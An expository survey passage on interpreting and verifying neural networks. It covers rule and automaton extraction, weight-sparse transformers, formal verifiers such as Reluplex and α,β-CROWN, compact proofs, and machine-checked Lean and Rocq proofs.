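Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on finding two kinds of site in DNA: promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene, and splice junctions, where it cuts out superfluous pieces. Their networks were easier to describe than most because they had built them from textbook rules, so every hidden unit started with a known meaning. They assumed that training would not change that meaning much.

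SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. Its rules agreed with the networks on 86% to 87% of training examples. The M-of-N method's rules agreed on 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, and the method reduced a promoter network with 3,000 links to nine rules. Some of these rules are still weighted sums, which add 3.8 for each match with one DNA pattern, subtract 3.0 for each match with another, and compare the total with 10. Towell and Shavlik concede that the rules are "somewhat murky".

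### One counting rule or 184,756 plain ones

If a unit is active when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are, one M-of-N rule can describe it. A list of plain conjunctions would need 252 entries, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten. The list can't be shorter because each set of five needs its own conjunction. If a conjunction left out one of the five, it would also be true when only the other four were active, and the unit is inactive in that case.

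The list for "at least 10 of 20" has 184,756 entries with ten conditions each. Odense and d'Avila Garcez base their measure of a rule's complexity on the total number of conditions, which in an "at least M of N" rule is M times the number of ways to choose M inputs from N.

A language with invented predicates falls in between. It can count step by step, with rules such as these:

```
three_of_first_seven ← three_of_first_six
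three_of_first_seven ← two_of_first_six, input_7
```

| What the unit computes | M-of-N rules | Rules with invented predicates | Plain conjunctions | Conditions in those conjunctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 2 of 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 1 | 55 | 252 | 1,260 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 1 | 210 | 184,756 | 1,847,560 |

All the descriptions in a row are exactly right, so their fidelity is equal. If comprehensibility is measured by size, whether the unit counts as readable depends on the rule language. A finding that a network has no readable description therefore applies only to the rule languages that the researchers tried.

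But a richer rule language doesn't always help the reader. If the language allows arbitrary weighted sums, every unit is already a single rule, so the extracted rules only restate the network. M-of-N rules are a reasonable compromise because a reader can check one by counting how many of its conditions hold, but the reader still has to know what the 20 inputs mean.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

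In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the network as a black box. Their method, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. A test can be an M-of-N condition, which is met when at least M of its N parts are true. Ordinary tree learners run short of data because every test divides the remaining examples between two branches. TREPAN generates new examples and has the network label them, so it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each test.

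TREPAN extends the tree where it expects to gain the most fidelity. The priority of a branch is

priority = share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

A branch that covers 40% of cases and matches the network on 90% of them has a priority of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. One that covers 1% of cases and matches on only half has a priority of 0.005, so it has to wait. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 tests, which means that a rare branch may never get its turn. The results were:

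| Task | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Fidelity | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of a tree learned directly from the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 10.0 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 11.2 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

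These trees are small enough to print on a page, and their predictions differ from the network's on 4% to 14% of new cases. Craven and Shavlik note that a close match may require a very large tree in some domains. They used tree size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test any readers.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each one. A finite automaton also reads symbol by symbol, but it moves between a fixed list of states. For example, an automaton needs only two states to track whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

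Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata with L*, an algorithm from 1987. L* needs a teacher that can classify any string and judge whether a proposed automaton is correct, supplying a counterexample if not. A trained network can classify strings, but checking an automaton against it is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states. If the two disagree on a string, they run it through the network. If the network shows that the automaton was wrong, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the map was too coarse, and they refine it.

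Nine networks of one common type were trained on random languages that each need a ten-state automaton. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, although one had 155. On average, they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the network's state space into a fixed grid, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states.

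The failures were just as informative. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last one it built had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. Only the networks that had learned a simple language properly had compact descriptions, and an auditor has less reason to worry about those networks.

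### Deeper networks

Early decompositional methods mostly handled networks with one hidden layer. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extended rule extraction to networks with several. This is harder because rules for a late layer refer to units in the layer before, which have rules of their own. For example, if a unit is active when at least 5 of 10 earlier units are active, and each of those needs at least 5 of its own 10 inputs, describing the unit takes 11 M-of-N rules, but 252⁶ (about 256 trillion) plain conjunctions over the 100 inputs.

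Odense and d'Avila Garcez asked a more modest question, namely how well an M-of-N rule can describe a unit in terms of the layer just before it. They searched for the rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity

where a larger β favours simpler rules. For one unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13, which is equivalent to 1,287 plain conjunctions. A small penalty on complexity replaced it with a 3-of-4 rule, equivalent to four conjunctions, which made 1.7 times as many errors. A heavy penalty left a single condition and about five times as many errors.

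The final layer, which picks the answer, was usually easy to describe. On three image datasets, simple rules matched it 98.7% to 99.9% of the time. In the hidden layers, Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. Even in one of the networks that was easier to describe, the error for the second layer rose from 6.1% to 9.6% as the rules got shorter. The search was heuristic and covered only M-of-N rules, so better rules may exist.

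Rules for the final layer alone don't explain much. A rule might be "the picture is a 7 if two of these three hidden units are active", but the reader then needs to know what makes those units active, and there are no good rules for that.

### What average fidelity leaves out

Suppose a medical network recommends a fatal dose for one patient in 10,000. If the rules extracted from it recommend a safe dose for that patient and match the network for everyone else, their fidelity is 99.99%. An auditor who reads the rules won't find the network's error, because the rules don't reproduce it.

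Towell and Shavlik found a similar pattern. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 95% of the training examples it classified correctly, but only 31% of those it got wrong. On promoters, the rules reproduced only 10% of the network's mistakes. The 31% and 10% figures rest on few errors, since the networks did well on their training data. They still make sense, because the method discards weak links, which Towell and Shavlik suspect cause many of the mistakes.

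Extracted rules can match a network less closely on inputs designed to fool it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested their network on 1,000 images of digits altered in this way, and it misclassified all of them. When they replaced its final layer with their most detailed M-of-N rules, it classified 376 correctly. The rules and the original network therefore disagreed on at least 37.6% of the altered images, although rules of this kind matched the final layer 99.6% of the time on ordinary images.

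To be 95% confident that the rules and the network disagree in fewer than one in a million cases, an auditor would need to test about 3 million random cases and find no disagreements. Even then, that confidence wouldn't extend to inputs an attacker chooses. Soundness and completeness cover every input, and researchers proved them for some of the rules extracted from DRUM, but none of the methods above provides them for a large network.

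### Using the rules instead of the network

Whether these disagreements matter depends on what the rules are for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* adopts an older distinction between extracting rules to replace a network and extracting them to explain it. Rules that correct the network's mistakes are better replacements for it, but they explain it less accurately.

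Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models from the start. If an explanation always agreed with the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data are tables of meaningful facts, many different models often predict about equally well, and she thinks it likely that a simple one is among them. One of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used by US courts.

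TREPAN's results support both sides. The networks were more accurate than decision trees learned directly from the data on all four tasks, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points, so in the 1990s interpretable models were less accurate. Rule-learning algorithms have improved since then. But on heart disease, TREPAN's trees recovered most of the difference in accuracy, and a hospital could have deployed the tree and discarded the network.

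The main objection to Rudin's position is that it works best for data whose columns are already meaningful. Images and text have no such columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation. For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but a deep network still computes the comparison. Interpretable models can also fail to help the people who read them, as the seven-rule strategy for the Island Game did. And an imperfect explanation can still be useful for finding faults, as the extraction that uncovered "25.net" was, even though it produced no automaton that anyone could have deployed.

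Rudin's argument is strong for loan applications and medical risk scores. For language models, no interpretable alternative has similar ability, so researchers have gone back to describing the network or changed how they train it.

### Rules for attention features

Language models are transformers, networks that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

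Friedman and colleagues started from features found by a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead used the model's weights to find pairs of tokens that activate it. For example, one feature is active when the current token is "then" and "If" came earlier. About 100 such "skip-gram" rules describe a majority of the features well, but the descriptions are worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 cases where the feature was off, and left out everything in between.

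Some features need other kinds of rule. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, unless "twitter" appears earlier in the text. That word draws attention away from the token that would have activated the feature. Someone who reads only the examples that activate the feature most strongly is unlikely to notice the exception, because those examples don't contain the word. Friedman and colleagues found such absence rules for more than a quarter of the features they studied in the first layer. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Counting and absence also kept ordinary Datalog from describing DRUM and R-GCN.

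Even a perfect set of these rules would predict when a feature is active, but not how later layers use it. Single neurons may be more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They used neurons to trace computations through ordinary models, which is a modern version of reading units one by one.

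### Transformers trained to be readable

The other option is to make the network itself easier to interpret. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained deep networks so that rules would be easier to extract (*Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*). At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues went further and trained small transformers on Python code with almost all weights set to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

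For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

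Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's failures. The model had to close a list with one bracket or, if the list was nested, with two. It estimated the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. With two open brackets, the average falls from 0.1 over 20 tokens to 0.01 over 200, so the researchers expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a fidelity score, because the researchers predicted an error on inputs they had not yet tried.

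It is less clear that the circuits show how the full model works. Pruning looks for any small part that can do the task, and the full model might do it differently. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit severely harms performance, but Drori (2026) replicated their main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations.

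Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks in advance. They took one non-zero weight at a time, set it to zero, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if switching the weight back on only where the rule held undid at least 75% of the damage, and switching it on everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions. These are the shares of non-zero weights with a rule that passed:

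| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, across ten new samples of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, ordinary | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule. In the ordinary models, nearly all the apparent successes disappeared on new text, so testing the rules only on the original text would have been badly misleading. The percentages are shares of weights, not of the model's behaviour. Among the weights with the largest effect in the sparse models, about a quarter had reliable rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound, because the rules could not easily express meaning or patterns that span many tokens. Each rule predicts when a weight matters but not what it does.

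The larger obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, and instead propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, with learned translations between the two models. In early experiments on simple coding tasks, changing a readable signal in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction, sharply in one task and more weakly in another.

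## Proving properties of a neural network itself

A verifier can also work directly on the network instead of the rules extracted from it. The weights define an exact mathematical function, so a program can search for an input for which the function violates a given property, or prove that no such input exists. This often succeeds for networks with a few inputs or a few million weights, but it is far from feasible for the largest language models.

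### A network as a list of constraints

Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(0, total). Here is a network with one input x and two such units:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
output = a + b
```

This is the running example of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*, an early verifier for ReLU networks. They write that the output always equals the input. The network actually computes the absolute value of x, so their statement is true for the inputs they check, from 0 to 1, but at −1 the output is 1.

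To prove a claim about the network, a verifier looks for a counterexample. If the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, the verifier adds two constraints to the three equations:

```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
output > 1.5
```

If no x satisfies all the constraints, the claim holds. The same method can prove that no input within a given distance changes the label. For a photo that the network labels "cat", the verifier lets each pixel value vary by up to ε in either direction and checks whether any other label can score at least as high as "cat".

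All of this is linear except the max. If the verifier assumes for each unit either that its total is positive or that it is not, only linear constraints remain, and standard algorithms solve those quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of assumptions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or r", and the task is to make them all true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can evaluate a clause:

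1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results, so with 50 clauses its output can reach 50 only if some assignment makes every clause true. The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, since three inputs of ⅓ would also satisfy a clause. A second output can enforce this by computing x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does.

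Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after repeatedly failing to correct the unit's value by other means. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the constraints often determined which case applied to each of the others. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which give the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

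Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It also proved a property concerning distant, much slower aircraft for 41 networks, taking about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, but timed out on four others.

Katz and colleagues also expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

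### Trading precision for speed

A faster approach is to compute bounds on each unit and pass them forward through the network. The simplest bounds are intervals. In the two-unit network, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The true maximum is 1, but the intervals don't capture the relationship between a and b, which can't both be 1.

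Linear bounds keep it. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel:

output ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the claim without splitting. Splitting also works, even with plain intervals. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. The same bound holds when x is at most 0.

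Linear bounds take more computation than intervals and are still not exact. At x = 0, the lines add up to 1 although the output is 0. This doesn't matter here because the worst case is at the ends of the range, but in a deep network the slack in one layer loosens the bounds in the next. Loose bounds can stop a verifier from proving a true property, but they can't make it prove a false one as long as it handles rounding errors correctly.

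### What the best verifiers can do

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on a shared set of problems with time limits. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), says that the best tools compute linear bounds on GPUs and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Thirteen tools competed, up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

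A success rate of 94% sounds as if the problem is nearly solved, but almost a third of the problems used networks with about 4,000 parameters. These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is appropriate in a given range of encounters |
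| ViT (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to an image leave the label unchanged |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing some or all pixels slightly leaves the label unchanged |

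The table lists the problems set in the competition, and the tools did not solve all of them. Parameter counts alone are also a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest cGAN network has only five inputs to vary. Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests. The ViT benchmark uses models cut to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced, to make verification feasible.

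Provable networks also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, one of them labels 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of all images stay correctly labeled under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. A similar network labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5% under changes of up to 8/255.

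The verifiers have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Verifiers and text

The safeNLP benchmark shows that a proof about text can leave a lot out. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the benchmark uses variants with typos, changed words or new phrasing, and a language model turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and it gives no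 guarantee for a new phrasing whose numbers fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 text samples, its method certified that very small changes (0.002) to the model's internal representation of the input would not change the predicted next token. But these certificates depend on an error estimate multiplied by a safety factor. The method certified 27 samples with a factor of 1.5, and the researchers raised the factor to 2 after tests exposed false certificates. Tests found no false certificates at 2, which is good evidence but not a proof.

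### Shorter proofs through understanding

These verifiers don't use information about how a network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether using such information makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

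The models work in a simple way. The attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this to write several kinds of proof that a model's accuracy is at least some value:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
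| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers well below the largest, and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of these transformers. For example, the model is right on the input 12, 40, 7, 23 if it is right on every input that keeps 40 as the largest number and 23 as the last, and fills the other places using only one of the remaining numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 23 or 7, 40, 7, 23. Using this property reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

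The third proof takes even less computation, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for models that are almost always right. Most of the gap comes from bounding parts of the model separately, as intervals did in the two-unit network. The proof assumes the worst value of each part even when those values can't occur together. The correction in the third proof accounts for some of the connection between parts, which doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

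Compact proofs have an advantage over the extracted rules described earlier because they allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, so the tightness of the bound also measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for the models that fitted their simplified description more closely.

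Proving properties of a network is difficult because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. If so, proofs about deep networks may have to be either very long or very weak.

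Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a type of layer that the first study left out, in a network that does modular arithmetic. People have also had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an extra network that finds features shared across a model's layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting proofs gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

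### Turning the network into a program

Another option is to convert the network into ordinary code and verify that instead. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this with a system called MIPS:

1. It trains recurrent networks of increasing size until one does the task perfectly, then looks for the smallest that can.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes.
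3. It looks for clusters in the network's internal states and tries to read them as bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that connect these values, and writes them out as a Python program.

In the network for adding binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits: the current digit of the sum and the carry. The resulting program is the addition method that children learn at school, in base 2. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which tests on examples could not establish. They did this step by hand.

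MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Its success depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| Bitwise logic (and, or, not, exclusive or) | 4 of 4 |
| Recall the current number, or one from up to five steps back | 6 of 6 |
| Add up the last two to seven numbers | 6 of 6 |
| Simulate simple physics | 3 of 4 |
| Add two numbers in base 2 to base 7 | 1 of 6 (base 2) |
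| Keep a running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 (modulo 3) |
| Find the smallest, largest or most common number so far | 0 of 5 |

Michaud and colleagues kept only the 62 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so the failures come from the conversion. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of internal states, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number, the network stored information as continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters.

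GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Today's models could write all these programs directly from a description. Converting a network is more useful if the network has learned an algorithm that nobody knows how to write, but MIPS has not yet found one. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first attempt, and they ultimately aim to develop provably safe AI systems.

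Researchers have since applied the idea to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a special transformer whose computations gradually become discrete, so its algorithm can be written in Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies an earlier design of this kind and finds that accuracy can fall as soft choices become discrete, as it did for the rule learners. One extracted program correctly counts seven occurrences of an item but can't output the answer, because seven is not among its output labels. The cause of this error can be found by reading the code, but not from an accuracy score.

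Other methods keep the network and attach a checkable description to part of it. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a transformer with explicit stand-ins and certifies how closely each one matches the original, but only on a particular dataset. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check small circuits on every input in a chosen domain. However, its proofs apply to a copy of the circuit that uses exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its numbers.

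### Size and the missing property

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. The limit on network size has risen, though. Some ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each. Faster hardware and better algorithms will probably raise the limit further.

Someone has to specify a property before a verifier can prove it. The inputs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "close and directly ahead" as a range for each number. Some other controllers have similar inputs, and a verifier can check a learned safety certificate for them in every state within set limits. The inputs to an image classifier are pixel values, and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on 150,528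 of them. Verifiers instead prove that the label stays the same under small changes to particular images. The proof doesn't cover other images, and it doesn't show that the label is correct.

The cGAN benchmark partly avoids this problem. It connects an image generator to the input of the network that estimates distance, so the verifier can vary the requested distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. "A vehicle 20 metres ahead" then becomes a range of inputs that the verifier can cover completely. But the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws it.

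For language models, the properties that researchers can specify for a verifier are even further from what people care about. The changes that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* considers are much smaller than the effect of replacing one token with another, so no user could cause them by typing. It would be more useful to prove that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, but nobody knows how to write that as a condition on tokens. A second network could classify whether an answer helps, but a proof based on its classifications would be only as reliable as that network.

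## Checking what a model produces

Even if a network is too large to verify, its output can be easy to verify. A language model might write a mathematical proof, or a program together with a proof that the program never crashes. A small program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic, so people have to trust the checker but not the model. By late 2026, language models had written proofs millions of lines long in this way, while the programs that differentiable logic learns usually have a handful of rules.

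The arrangement works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof after 5,000 attempts is over 99%, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

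### A Lean proof, step by step

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. This Lean code defines ancestors by the same two rules as before and proves that every grandparent is an ancestor:

```
variable {Person : Type} (parent : Person → Person → Prop)

inductive Ancestor : Person → Person → Prop
  | direct {x y} : parent x y → Ancestor x y
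  | further {x y z} : parent x z → Ancestor z y → Ancestor x y

theorem grandparent_is_ancestor {x y z : Person}
    (h1 : parent x z) (h2 : parent z y) : Ancestor parent x y :=
  .further h1 (.direct h2)
```

The first line allows any collection of people and any parent relation. The definition gives two ways to prove that someone is an ancestor. "Direct" turns a proof that x is a parent of y into a proof that x is an ancestor of y. "Further" combines a proof that x is a parent of z with a proof that z is an ancestor of y. The theorem has two assumptions, h1 (x is a parent of z) and h2 (z is a parent of y), and its last line is the proof.

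In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore resembles the check by which a compiler stops a program from adding a number to a name. The part of Lean that does this, the kernel, works from the inside out:

1. By assumption, h2 is a proof that z is a parent of y.
2. "Direct" needs a proof about a parent, and h2 is one. The result is a proof that z is an ancestor of y.
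3. "Further" needs a parent fact and an ancestor fact that share the person in the middle. h1 ends with z and the result of step 2 begins with z, so they fit. The result is a proof that x is an ancestor of y.
4. The theorem's statement is that x is an ancestor of y. This matches, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If a model had swapped h1 and h2, step 3 would have failed. Because h2 ends with y, "further" would have required an ancestor fact that begins with y, but the available one begins with x.

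Lean is a large piece of software. The parts outside the kernel fill in details that the author left out, such as which person is z, and help people write code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that people need to trust only the kernel.

### Why this scales when soft logic did not

∂ILP reserves memory for every ground version of a rule. The Lean proof takes two steps and covers families of any size, because the kernel compares variables without listing people. The kernel also checks only the derivation the model wrote, not every derivation the rules allow.

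Gradients don't pass through the logic. Developers train the language model separately, and the logic's rules are definite from the start, so nobody has to convert continuous weights into rules afterwards. Developers can still train a model by rewarding it for proofs the checker accepts, but this requires only a yes-or-no result from the checker. The proof doesn't have to be faithful to the model that wrote it, because it doesn't describe that model.

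A Lean proof can also define any new concept it needs, whereas ∂ILP is limited to what its templates allow. Lean's kernel checks that each definition is well formed and treats the new concept like any other.

A Datalog query always finishes, but Lean's logic is so expressive that no algorithm can settle every statement in it. A model may search for months without finding a proof, and its failure doesn't show that the statement is false.

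### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers proved properties of software long before language models could help, but the work was slow. By 2009, seL4, a small operating system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C code. According to Kleppmann, proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

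Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that the company's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the project with a company called Theorem, and it took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

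The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a computer feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that none is left. The project turned the tests into proofs:

1. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers worked with its compiled form, as instructions for RISC-V, a family of computer chips.
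2. They expressed the expected outcome of the test as a formal property. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).
3. Claude wrote a proof of this property for Rocq, another proof assistant.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

Claude succeeded in producing proofs for 239 entry points. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not replace the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, which nobody could realistically read in full. It gives around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

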